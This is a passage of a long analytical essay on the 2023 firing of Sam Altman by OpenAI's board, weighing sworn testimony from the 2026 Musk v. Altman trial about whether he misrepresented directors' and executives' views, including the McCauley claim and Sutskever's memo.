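Altman's defenders can fairly point out that the directors who fired him had also organised in private. Sutskever testified that one or more of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for the screenshots that went into his memo. He sent the memo in a disappearing e-mail because he worried that it would leak. The four directors also left Brockman, the chair, out of the meeting to dismiss Altman, which Fortune (2023) called unusual, since the chair normally decides when a board meets.

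According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), the four signed a document ending Altman's employment on 16 November, the day before the announcement. If the 2016 rules still applied, four signatures were also enough to remove Altman and Brockman as directors without telling either man beforehand. The remaining four would then have been the whole board and could have dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. It is unclear whether they proceeded in that order. Altman could have removed Toner the same way if he had collected four signatures.

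Sutskever said he kept the memo from Altman because Altman would have found a way to end the discussions. The vote count lends some weight to this reason, since the four had exactly the majority they needed and Altman could have kept his job by winning back one of them. Sutskever did change sides within three days of the announcement, though by then nearly the whole staff was threatening to leave and he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed".

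Murati, who had supplied many of the screenshots in the memo, said in testimony quoted by Robertson and colleagues that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" in firing Altman and had not been transparent. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Toner also had a personal interest in the result, since Altman was trying to remove her, and the other directors who wanted to fire him had only three votes without hers. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that a conflict of interest did not appear to have been an issue in the firing, unless the directors had acted mainly to entrench themselves as an "effective altruist" bloc.

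Hiding a plan from Altman is different from telling a director something false about a colleague. All four signed the document of 16 November, so none had to rely on someone else's report of how another would vote. But Sutskever never sent Altman the memo, so Altman could not correct anything in it before they signed.

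## How the directors came to see a pattern of dishonesty

The independent directors already doubted some of what Altman told them before anyone asked McCauley about Toner's seat. In autumn 2023, Sutskever and Murati brought them complaints from inside the company. The claim about McCauley gave the directors an example from their own board, and Sutskever's memo gave them many more from the executive team. In mid-November, they decided that they could no longer trust what Altman told them. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" and that the directors had spoken among themselves of "a pattern of behavior".

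An argument that there was a pattern of dishonesty depends on how many separate cases there were and how well anyone had checked them. The directors knew of some cases firsthand and had heard about others through two or three people.

### GPT-4's safety approvals and the test in India

The doubts went back at least to December 2022, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI of an excerpt from Hagey's book, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

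Altman could have made that mistake innocently, by confusing features the reviewers had discussed with features they had approved. But he was telling the directors what other people had decided, not giving his own opinion of the enhancements, and the directors had not been there to hear the decision. The McCauley claim, ten months later, also reported someone else's view to directors who had not heard it themselves.

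Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the deployment safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. Because Microsoft ran the test, the procedural lapse was primarily Microsoft's, and how much blame Altman deserves depends on when he found out. The omission still worried the directors, perhaps more than the wrong count of approvals, because they could check what Altman told them but had no reason to ask about a test nobody had mentioned.

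The directors had other complaints from the same period, including Altman's ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund and the launch of ChatGPT, which they learned about from social media. Toner told the court that the directors worried less about ChatGPT's safety than about Altman's leadership and his relationships with investors, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which reproduces a Business Insider report from the trial.

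Altman answered in general terms at trial. He said there had been "misunderstandings" and "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The directors did not treat the events of 2022 as grounds for dismissal at the time. Altman kept his job for most of another year, and the directors dismissed him only after people who worked for him complained.

### Sutskever and Murati come forward

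Ortutay and O'Brien report that, according to Toner's testimony, a starting point for the decision was when Sutskever got in touch to confide his concerns. As chief scientist, he was well placed to form them, whereas the independent directors had less direct contact with the company. In his deposition, Sutskever estimated that McCauley came to the offices about as often as the board met, and said he believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. He thought both had "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations, though he found it hard to judge.

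Sutskever also already believed that Altman should go when he assembled the evidence, though accounts differ on when he began. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he told the jury he had spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's dishonesty for the board. ABC7 News puts it at "months". In his deposition, he said that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that he compiled the screenshots after talking to the independent directors, because they asked for them. The testimony and the deposition could both be true if he was keeping material before anybody requested it.

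According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati also told directors of her doubts about Altman's leadership, and she, Toner and Sutskever began to document what he did. Reuters reports that Sutskever testified he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

But she also signed the letter in which staff threatened to leave unless Altman came back, and she later criticised how the board had acted. She still repeated her complaints about him under oath, which makes it hard to attribute them to a wish to see him fired.

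### A claim the directors could check themselves

Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview, quoted by Fortune, that directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman when they heard that McCauley supposedly wanted Toner off the board. The McCauley claim therefore cannot have started their suspicions, but it mattered because it was so easy to check.

To check what Altman had said about McCauley's view of Toner, a director only had to ask McCauley. She was one of the people investigating, so nobody outside the group needed to hear about it. Other allegations were harder to check. A director who wanted to know whether the deployment safety board had approved a feature needed its records or a member of staff who had been involved. To find out whether Altman had set two executives against each other, a director would have had to question people who reported to him, any of whom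 might have told him.

Her answer also affected how the directors could reasonably judge the complaints from staff. They had to take Murati's word that Altman had misreported what a colleague had said. Once they believed that he had misrepresented one director's views to another, the same behaviour towards executives would have seemed much more likely. In the testimony that Slashdot reproduces, Toner described the worry that Altman was "inserting words into other people's mouths" to get people to do what he wanted.

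But the directors still had to rely on whoever had heard Altman make the claim. If Hagey is right, that was Sutskever, who also wrote the memo, so the example they had checked most thoroughly depended partly on the same witness as many they hadn't checked. The example would be considerably stronger if D'Angelo had also heard the claim, but no named source has confirmed that he did.

### The Sutskever memo

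Sutskever could not remember when the independent directors had asked him for the memo, so it is unclear whether they asked before or after McCauley's denial. He said he had already told the three directors what he thought of Altman, and that they were concerned. They then wanted what he called "supporting screenshots".

Sutskever also wrote a similar memo critical of Brockman. According to Tech Brew's account of an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, one of his memos opened with a list of things of which Altman showed "a consistent pattern". The first item was "Lying", and the list also included undermining his executives and "pitting his execs against one another". Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that this was his view at the time and that he thought the appropriate action was "termination".

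He said he aimed to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati.

The memo's section "Pitting People Against Each Other" included an example headed "Daniela versus Mira", about Murati and Daniela Amodei, an OpenAI executive who later co-founded Anthropic. Another example concerned her brother Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who according to the memo had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. When Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked whether the conditions were fair, Sutskever said that he did not know them precisely but that his overall sense was that they were not, and that Altman should have refused them outright. His complaint was that Altman avoided a confrontation, which may well have left Brockman and Sutskever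 exposed but does not show that Altman lied to anyone.

Another entry, about a colleague the memo calls Jakub, came closer to the charge of lying. This was evidently Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied, undermined him and Murati, and pitted Jakub against him. When Eddy asked what the lie was, Sutskever answered that Altman had been telling him and Jakub "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". This was partly first-hand evidence, since Sutskever knew what Altman had told him. But he also had a personal stake, because he lost some of his responsibilities that October.

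Eddy took him through much of the memo and asked where each allegation came from:

| Subject | Sutskever's source | What he did to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's account of Jason Kwon's opinion on a safety review | Screenshots from Murati | Did not speak to Kwon |
| Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive | Did not speak to Lightcap |
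| How Brockman left an earlier employer | Murati | Did not ask Brockman |
| Daniela Amodei and Murati | Murati | Described no check |
| "Subtle retaliation" against Murati for her feedback | Screenshots from Murati | Did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had been at meetings between Murati and Altman |
| Conflicting messages to Sutskever and Jakub | His own dealings with Altman, at least in part | Was involved himself |

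The claim about Y Combinator had passed through two people before it reached the directors, and Altman maintains that the firm never fired him, according to Tech Brew. When asked why he had not raised the claim about Brockman with Brockman himself, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

The memo named other people the directors might want to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone followed this up, and he did not remember discussing it with the other directors. The others could have made enquiries without telling him. But each extra conversation would have increased the risk that Altman would hear of the plan, so the secrecy the four thought necessary made the allegations harder to test.

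According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), some directors treated the documents as proof. They had good reason to take the documents seriously, because Sutskever was a senior colleague with much to lose. But he had written them to make the case for dismissal, at the request of people already considering it, and a document written for that purpose would naturally leave out evidence in Altman's favour.

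### Altman's account of Jason Kwon's opinion

One entry in the memo closely resembles the McCauley claim. Sutskever titled it "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to the deployment safety board. OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of its main model, and the dispute was over whether the model had to go through DSB review.

Murati testified under oath that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared the model to skip the review. When lawyers asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. According to AI Directory, a site that summarises technology news, Murati had asked Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure that the model went through the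 review.

Unlike the McCauley claim, this episode has a named witness, Murati, who says under oath that Altman made the statement to her. She also checked it with the person he had cited. The directors only had to believe Murati, and McCauley mentioned in her deposition that they had screenshots.

The evidence for intent is weaker. A lawyer's advice on whether a modified model needs a new review can be complicated, and Altman may have misunderstood Kwon in conversation. OpenAI told *The New Yorker* that the matter was not a big deal. Kwon does not seem to have thought it a reason to dismiss Altman either, since he accused the directors of endangering the company on the evening of the firing.

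Sutskever gave the directors a section accusing Altman of lying about a safety procedure, but he knew less about the episode than the section's title implied. He had not talked to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and he told Eddy that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He now realised that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review either, though "back then, I thought I knew it".

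### The alleged coup plot

Farrow and Marantz report an older incident in *The New Yorker*, from when Dario and Daniela Amodei were still at OpenAI. Altman reportedly accused them of plotting a coup against him and said a senior executive, whom the article does not name, had told him about it. When the Amodeis asked the executive about this, the executive denied having said it. Altman told the magazine that this was not quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused them only of political behaviour.

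The accusation would have been awkward to invent, because the people Altman was talking to could immediately ask the supposed source, and did. He may have sincerely misunderstood the executive, or spoken carelessly and been found out. The executive might also have said something of the kind and not wanted to admit it in front of the Amodeis. Someone who has complained about colleagues in private has an obvious motive to deny it to their faces, whereas McCauley has held to her denial for years, including under oath.

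The story's source also calls for some caution. Semafor reports that the investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors. But Amodei witnessed the conversation, and anything he wrote while still at OpenAI would be harder to attribute to business rivalry.

The directors knew about the Kwon episode when they fired Altman, but there is no comparable sign that they knew about the Amodei one. Toner joined the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left, and neither she nor McCauley cites it in their reported testimony. The memo did discuss both Amodeis, but the passages that Eddy raised concern other disputes. There are now three reported occasions on which Altman allegedly credited a view to someone who then disowned it. In November 2023 the directors probably knew of two, or three if they counted the GPT-4 approvals, where he had credited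 a decision to a committee that had not made it.

### How much several reports from one person are worth

If four people who have never compared notes each describe being misled by the same man, it is hard to believe that all four are mistaken. But one person who describes four such incidents may be resentful, or may habitually take ambiguous remarks as lies, and any such fault would affect all four stories.

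The difference can be large, as a calculation with purely illustrative numbers shows. Suppose that a director starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that Altman habitually misleads people, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a damaging report is three times as likely to reach the director if he does than if he does not. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by three:

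- One report gives odds of 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent.
- Four independent reports give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, so the odds are 81 to 4, or about 95 per cent.
- Four reports that all stand or fall with one person's reliability are worth no more than one, and leave the director at 43 per cent.
- One further report from an independent source raises that 43 per cent to odds of 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent.

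The memo falls between four independent reports and one report told four times. Besides describing events to Sutskever, Murati gave him screenshots, including some of text messages between Altman and Brockman. A reader can judge a genuine message without trusting the person who passed it on. Murati influenced this evidence mostly by choosing what to pass on, and an authentic screenshot can still mislead if it leaves out the next message, which would have explained it.

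Sutskever came to regret treating Murati's information as settled when he should have treated it as a lead. He told Eddy that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that second-hand knowledge can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation". He did not withdraw his accusations, and when she asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

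The directors had evidence that did not come through Murati. Toner had found out about the GPT-4 approvals, McCauley knew her own opinion of Toner, and Sutskever had heard Altman's side of the Jakub dispute directly from him. Directors who spoke to Murati also got a first-hand account of what Altman had told her about Kwon. Perhaps four people therefore had personal knowledge of part of four different events, which is a much better basis for suspecting a pattern than a long memo from a single source. But their accounts were not fully independent, because by November they had been discussing Altman with one another for weeks, and people who do that tend to start describing events in the same way.

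A chief executive probably passes on other people's opinions hundreds of times a year, and some of those reports will be wrong even if he is scrupulous. Nobody at OpenAI was keeping track of the times Altman described a colleague's view correctly. A handful of inaccurate reports over several years might reflect habitual deceit or ordinary carelessness, and the number alone cannot show which, even with more witnesses.

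In the cases the directors knew about, each alleged mistake made it easier for Altman to do what he wanted: to present the GPT-4 features as approved, to release GPT-4 Turbo without a review, or to remove Toner. If he were merely careless, he should sometimes have overstated the opposition to his plans. This supports the directors' view, but less strongly than it seems to, because people remember and report the mistakes that hurt them, and they would have had much less cause to complain if he had wrongly told his staff that the lawyers had forbidden something.

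### The testimony about a pattern

In May 2026, jurors saw recorded depositions in which the directors and Murati gave their view of Altman. Toner complained about his candor and his resistance to board oversight. This is close to the 2023 charge about his candor, which suggests that her reasons had not changed much. Her complaints are also general enough to fit anything from repeated lies to a habit of telling directors too little.

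McCauley was harsher in her testimony, which jurors watched on 7 May and which gave Atkins (2026) the headline *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. She spoke of "repeated crisis events stemming from Sam's behavior", according to Harrison Dupré in *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*. Slashdot quotes her as describing a "culture of lying and culture of deceit" and reports that one example she gave was that Altman had allegedly misled others about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review.

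McCauley's statement that Altman misrepresented her own views carries more weight than her description of the culture. She did not work at OpenAI, so she must have based most of that description on what employees told her, and at least some of it probably came from Murati and Sutskever. The GPT-4 Turbo example certainly involved Murati, so McCauley's and Murati's evidence on that episode should not count as two separate confirmations.

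The staff's letter shows that nearly all of OpenAI's employees preferred Altman's return to the likely alternative, but it is little evidence of whether they thought him honest, and it does not refute the talk of a toxic culture. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that she had supported his return because she thought it was the best way to stop the company from falling apart, and Slashdot reports that she feared it might collapse into Microsoft. Sutskever gave much the same reason for signing.

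Murati answered more narrowly. Lawyers asked whether by the autumn of 2023 she had found Altman candid and truthful with her, and she said, "Not always". She answered "yes" when asked whether he had undermined her as chief technology officer and whether he had pitted executives against one another, Harrison Dupré reports. These questions follow the opening list of the Sutskever memo almost item by item. Murati had supplied most of the material for that memo, so her testimony does not independently corroborate it. But she now stands by her complaints under penalty of perjury, which the directors could not have known when they acted on them.

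Altman told the court that he did not agree with testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. Harrison Dupré reported that when Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, asked about McCauley's accusation, Altman replied that he had not heard her testimony.

### Why distrust was enough

The directors had to decide whether they could do their job with Altman as chief executive, which did not require proving that he was a liar. They worded their charge about his candor accordingly, complaining that he was hindering the board's work.

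Most boards depend on the chief executive for information, but this one depended on Altman more than most because its independent members were outsiders who met from time to time. They could hardly hold a fast-moving company to its mission if they did not know which models had passed a safety review, or who had approved them. Harrison Dupré quotes McCauley's testimony that she had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them. Schizer, the law professor testifying for Musk, told the court that a board and a chief executive have to work together to see that the mission is followed, and that if the chief executive is withholding information, "it's a big problem". Few people who study boards would disagree with that principle, but whether Altman did withhold information, and how often, is disputed.

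A director who heard Altman describe a colleague's view would have to check with that colleague before relying on it, whether he had lied about McCauley or had carelessly turned a vague remark into a firm opinion. The directors would also have to check his accounts of what the lawyers thought and what the deployment safety board had approved. Three part-time directors could not check everything, and after the test in India they knew they might never hear about some of what they needed to check.

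The directors could have tried something less drastic, such as asking the deployment safety board to report to them directly, insisting that important approvals reach them in writing, or showing Altman the allegations and warning him that he would lose his job if it happened again. Written reports would have dealt quite well with the GPT-4 approvals, but not with private calls in which he told one director what another thought. A warning might have stopped the calls, but Altman would also have learned that his job was in danger while he still had time to win back one of the four votes against him. Whether that risk justified giving him no chance to answer depends on how much reason the directors already had to distrust him, and the unchecked parts of the memo were no help in judging that.

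## Altman's account and the readings that favour him

No published account describes anyone asking Altman about the McCauley claim before the directors dismissed him. His account has emerged piecemeal since then. He concedes that he handled the dispute with Toner badly but denies that he meant to deceive the board.

### What he concedes

Apart from the spokesperson's remark that Altman remembered the conversations differently, his earliest defence appeared in Duhigg's December 2023 article, which reports that he admitted to being "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. According to The Decoder, he saw the talks about Toner's seat as a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate" and thought some directors lacked experience and found their responsibilities intimidating.

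This defence is coherent. On this account, Altman believed that a director had hurt the company during an FTC investigation and clumsily asked her colleagues whether she should stay, and people new to boardroom politics mistook ordinary lobbying for a plot. But the account reached Duhigg through a person familiar with Altman's perspective, so it is unclear how much of the wording is Altman's own. "Debate" is also a generous word for private conversations that left out the director whose seat was at stake.

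Altman took questions from reporters when he rejoined the board in March 2024. "I could have handled that situation with more grace and care," he said of his dealings with a former director, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted by thezvi. "I apologize for that." The report does not name the director, but Altman almost certainly meant Toner.

That is a real apology, since he regrets his own conduct and not just how others reacted to it, but it covers only his manner. He does not say that he told anyone something untrue, and he could have made the same apology even if everything he told the other directors was accurate. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reports that on the same occasion he complained of "people with an agenda" who leaked information to harm the company and "pit us against each other". Duhigg's source had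 accused Altman of doing much the same to the directors.

Later that month he talked about the firing on Lex Fridman's podcast. Dixit (2024), in *‘Painful, chaotic, shameful’*, quotes him as saying he had learned "a lot about structure and incentives" and "what we need out of a board". These lessons are about how to design a board rather than what a chief executive should tell it.

He was more reflective with Farrow and Marantz, who interviewed him more than a dozen times for their 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. He blamed the criticism on having been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially when he was younger. He also defended his changes of position as a sensible response to a fast-moving field. When they asked whether running an AI company required unusual integrity, he first replied that many businesses could have a huge effect on society. He later sent a statement saying that the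 job did require it, and that he felt the responsibility every day.

### On the witness stand

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Questioned first by OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, he said the board had told him only that he was not consistently candid and had refused to explain why (Lopatto and Field, 2026, reporting live for *The Verge*). He recalled warning the directors that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and being told that it was too late to stop. Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco report in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’* that he called the events an "incredible betrayal".

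In this part of his testimony, Altman denied that he had tried to deceive the board. *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026) gives a fuller version, in which he says that he feels bad about the misunderstandings, "but that was never my intent". A misunderstanding can start with either person, so his statement leaves open the possibility that he left directors with a false belief, though he does not identify the belief or the director.

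Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said, an answer that he quickly changed to a plain yes, according to Quartz (2026). WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* records the questions that followed, as closely as its reporter could take them down:

| Molo's question | Altman's answer |
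|---|---|
| Did he always tell the truth? | "I'm sure there is some time in my life where I have not." |
| Did he tell lies to advance his business interests? | "No." |
| Had he misled people he did business with? | "I do not think so." |
| Did they think so? | He could not answer for other people. |
| Had people he did business with repeatedly called him a liar? | "I've heard people say that." |

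Altman's first answer was easy to turn into a headline, but it is the only believable reply to that question. He took longer to answer the question about misleading business partners. *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that he first said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and that Molo had to tell him this was not the question.

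Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley and asked whether Altman agreed with their testimony about his honesty. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. It is odd to reject testimony without knowing what it was, although he may have been rejecting Molo's summary. He would not concede that the old board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

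Reporters in the courtroom read his manner differently. WIRED thought he tried to evade the questions about his accusers, while Lopatto wrote that he answered insulting questions "rather mildly" and seemed hurt and confused. Neither impression helps much in deciding what he said to another director in 2023. After more than ten minutes, the judge wanted Molo to move on from the people who had called Altman a liar.

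Molo's approach may have worked on a jury, but it let Altman reply with statements about his own character. Altman would have found that harder if Molo had asked him what he told Sutskever about McCauley. The published reports of the cross-examination do not record such a question.

### No direct answer about McCauley

Altman is not known to have specifically denied, admitted or explained the McCauley claim. The nearest thing to a denial came in 2023, when the spokesperson disputed the directors' account as a whole without saying which part was wrong. Altman may have meant his testimony about misunderstandings to include McCauley, but he did not mention her in that answer as reporters quote it. The court unsealed only part of his 2025 deposition, and the extracts Heath published concern matters such as his investments and OpenAI's valuation. He may have addressed the claim in the rest of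 the deposition, or in testimony that no reporter quoted.

Altman's silence is weak evidence against him. Musk first sued in February 2024, and a lawyer would probably have told Altman to say as little as possible about the firing during the case. He may also never have been asked the question directly.

Altman has, however, disputed other allegations in detail. He told *The New Yorker* that he had accused Dario and Daniela Amodei only of political behaviour, and that he had not resisted leaving Y Combinator. If he never told anyone that McCauley wanted Toner gone, he could say so in one sentence, or explain why he believed it if he did say it and thought it was true.

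### How it could have been an honest mistake

Altman has not offered any of the following explanations. Under each one, the directors' evidence could be largely accurate without Altman having lied.

Altman may have read too much into something McCauley said about the paper. She could plausibly have criticised it, as Sutskever did. Her reply of "absolutely false" was about whether she wanted Toner removed, and it could have been truthful even if she had complained to Altman about the paper a week earlier.

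During the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, Murati asked Jason Kwon on Slack about the legal clearance that Altman had cited. Kwon answered that he was "confused where sam got that impression", according to Farrow and Marantz. Read literally, his reply describes a misunderstanding, but it may also just be how a company lawyer writes about his boss.

This explanation assumes a conversation between Altman and McCauley that nobody has described, and it fits only the milder versions of the claim. It is even less likely if Duhigg's source was right that several directors felt Altman had misrepresented them. One remark could easily be misheard, but it would be a strange coincidence if several were misheard within a few weeks and all of them added to the apparent support for removing Toner.

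Another possibility is that Altman guessed at McCauley's opinion and passed the guess on as fact. Mark Jacobstein, an older colleague whom investors had asked to act as Altman's "babysitter", saw a similar habit in him years before at Loopt, the location-sharing start-up Altman ran in his twenties. Jacobstein told Hagey that with Altman there was "a blurring" between thinking he could perhaps accomplish something and having already done it. Altman might likewise have treated a director's vote he expected as one he already had.

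But it is hard to see why Altman would have guessed that McCauley was against Toner. Both women had recently objected, along with D'Angelo, to his proposed donation to Will Hurd. A guess also cannot explain the versions in which he reported something McCauley had said, because he would have known that she had not said it. Even in the mildest version, he would have lacked candour in not saying that he was guessing about a colleague's vote.

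The listener could also have been mistaken. Altman might have said that other directors were unhappy with Toner, or that McCauley would not stand in the way, and the listener might have remembered this as McCauley wanting Toner out. McCauley's denial does not count against this explanation, because she was not part of the conversation and can only speak to her own views. This explanation also fits OpenAI's response better than the other two do, since the company said that Altman remembered the conversations differently, not that he had been wrong about McCauley.

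If Hagey is right that the listener was Sutskever, there are reasons to doubt his memory or his impartiality. He had wanted to replace Altman for at least a year, and by 2025 he could not recall the specifics of their discussion about Toner. He had also believed Murati's bad reports of Altman without checking them. But when the directors compared notes, he was presumably recalling a conversation from within the previous three weeks or so, and people don't usually add a colleague's name by accident. A second listener would make a faulty memory implausible, but no named source has confirmed that there was one.

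Perhaps the most ordinary of these explanations is that Altman read too much into a director's remark. The sworn evidence least weakens the explanation that the person he spoke to misunderstood him. All of them would be much easier to judge if Altman gave his own account of the conversation.

### "I can't change my personality"

After the board fired Altman, Farrow and Marantz write, it pressed him on a tense call to acknowledge a pattern of deception. According to people on the call, he said repeatedly, "This is just so fucked up," and then, "I can't change my personality."

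Altman told the magazine he did not recall the exchange. He suggested he might have meant something like "I do try to be a unifying force", and said this trait had helped him build a successful company. A board member, unnamed in the article, took his original remark as a confession that Altman lied to people and was "not going to stop".

Neither paraphrase is close to Altman's actual remark that he can't change his personality. Altman was guessing at the meaning of a sentence he did not remember, and someone refusing to change is unlikely to mean that he is a "unifying force". The board member read an admission of lying into a sentence that contains none. Somebody who has just lost his job and hears that he is habitually deceitful might well say this simply because he thinks the accusation is about his personality. The remark would be stronger evidence if a recording showed the exact question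 he was answering.

Altman's description of himself as a conflict avoider is more useful, because it overlaps with what his accusers say. In one of the memos, Sutskever worried about giving control of powerful AI to someone who "just tells people what they want to hear". The unnamed board member described "a strong desire to please people, to be liked in any given interaction". His accusers disagree with him about whether he cared if people ended up deceived. The board member thought Altman had almost no concern about the consequences.

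A tendency to avoid conflict would explain some of the memo's complaints quite well, such as Altman's failure to give Dario Amodei a clear yes or no, or the conflicting things he told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki. It explains the McCauley claim less well, because trying to remove a director starts a conflict, and telling Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner out would not have soothed him unless Altman knew that Sutskever already agreed. But it could explain how Altman went about seeking Toner's removal. He accepted her apology and then complained to her colleagues, which spared him an argument with her. Citing McCauley would also have spared him from being the only person asking for Toner to go.

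Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI director who was not on the board in 2023, told *The New Yorker* that Altman was "not this Machiavellian villain" and that he was able, to the point of "fecklessness", to convince himself of the shifting claims in his sales pitches. She said he was "too caught up in his own self-belief".

If Yoon is right, Altman may have sincerely believed that McCauley was on his side, because he needed her to be. He would then not have lied in the usual sense of saying something he believed to be false. This would be a real defence to a charge of dishonesty but little comfort to the directors, since warning him that they would check what he said would do less good if he had persuaded himself than if he were a calculating liar. However, Yoon was speaking about his character in general, and her quoted remarks don't show that she knew about the October 2023 conversations.

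### The case against the directors

Altman's supporters have often answered the allegations by questioning the people who made them, and some of their criticisms are fair. Toner is the easiest to question because she had the most to gain from the claim that he had lied to get rid of her. But the other three directors who voted to fire him were not at risk of losing their seats, and Sutskever had at one point supported her removal. McCauley's denial is about her own opinion, so it does not depend on Toner's account.

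Sutskever's deposition gives the critics a better argument. He testified that over the weekend after the firing, probably on the Saturday, Toner told the other directors of a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. He said he was "very unhappy about it", while the others were "a lot more supportive", and he recalled that Toner was the most supportive. This looks very bad to anyone who already thought that her paper favoured Anthropic.

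The timing makes the merger proposal look less like a plan. By Sutskever's account it came after the dismissal, and executives were warning that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Merging with Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, was one way to keep the work going. The talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began, over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. The account is also one participant's memory of a frantic weekend, and Sutskever disliked the idea. It is relevant to whether Toner wanted OpenAI to remain independent, but it has no obvious bearing on what Altman had said about McCauley a few weeks earlier.

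Suspicion of an ideological motive arose in the days after the firing. Chris Lehane, a communications strategist who advised Altman that weekend, maintained that rogue effective altruists had staged a coup. Reid Hoffman told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the firing might be due to "effective-altruism craziness". At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer had him confirm that Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever associated Karnofsky with Open Philanthropy, Toner's former employer.

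Those connections are real, and a director who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic will probably have less patience with a chief executive she distrusts. But the complaints Sutskever and Murati brought to the board were mostly about how Altman treated executives and what he told them, and someone with no interest in effective altruism could have made them. According to OpenAI's own summary of the later WilmerHale review, concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the decision to remove Altman. Lehane and Hoffman were not neutral judges of the directors' motives either, since Lehane was working to get Altman reinstated and Hoffman was an investor in OpenAI.

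The criticism of the board's competence is harder to answer, partly because it comes from people who were not defending Altman. Yoon called the directors "J.V. people who've never done anything", comparing them to a school's junior team. Sutskever blamed inexperience for the rushed process. He also testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about losing Altman, but within days nearly all of them were threatening to leave.

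The Decoder reports that the directors moved fast because they feared Altman would otherwise stop them. His rapid return suggests that they judged his influence correctly, even if they badly misjudged the staff. Their haste does not make the McCauley claim any less likely to be true, but it left the evidence thinner than it needed to be. A more experienced board might have asked each director to promptly write down what Altman had said, then asked Altman about it, and also checked the second-hand material in Sutskever's memo.

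The directors also published no evidence. Hoffman made calls to find out whether Altman had committed a clear offence, and told *The New Yorker* that he had been "looking for embezzlement, or sexual harassment, and I just found nothing". These were the wrong things to look for, because misleading a director on the telephone leaves no trace in the accounts, but the board had given him nothing better to look for. Altman's complaint that the directors would not give him reasons is fair for their first conversation. On the later call, according to other participants, they at least told him that they believed he had a pattern of deceiving people.

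Farrow and Marantz write that the board followed legal advice to keep its public statement short. Much of the evidence had also come from Murati, who was by then running the company, so the directors could not easily describe the executives' complaints without exposing her. According to The Verge, Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision to fire Altman.

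That reason does not apply to the McCauley claim. Toner and McCauley were directors and could have described it without naming any employee, although they might have had to identify Sutskever as the listener. They may have thought it would sound petty or draw attention to Toner's interest in the outcome. Their silence meant that staff had to choose that week between Altman and an accusation with no details, and that Altman had no specific allegation to answer in public until newspapers printed McCauley's denial in December 2023.

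## What the law firm's review and the 2026 trial established

The WilmerHale review, which ended in March 2024, and the 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman* both examined Altman's dismissal, but neither led to a public finding on whether Altman misreported McCauley's view of Toner. WilmerHale's lawyers may have formed an opinion on this, but OpenAI has not published one. The jury in Oakland did not have to decide the question because it found that Musk had sued too late.

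### An inquiry as a condition of leaving

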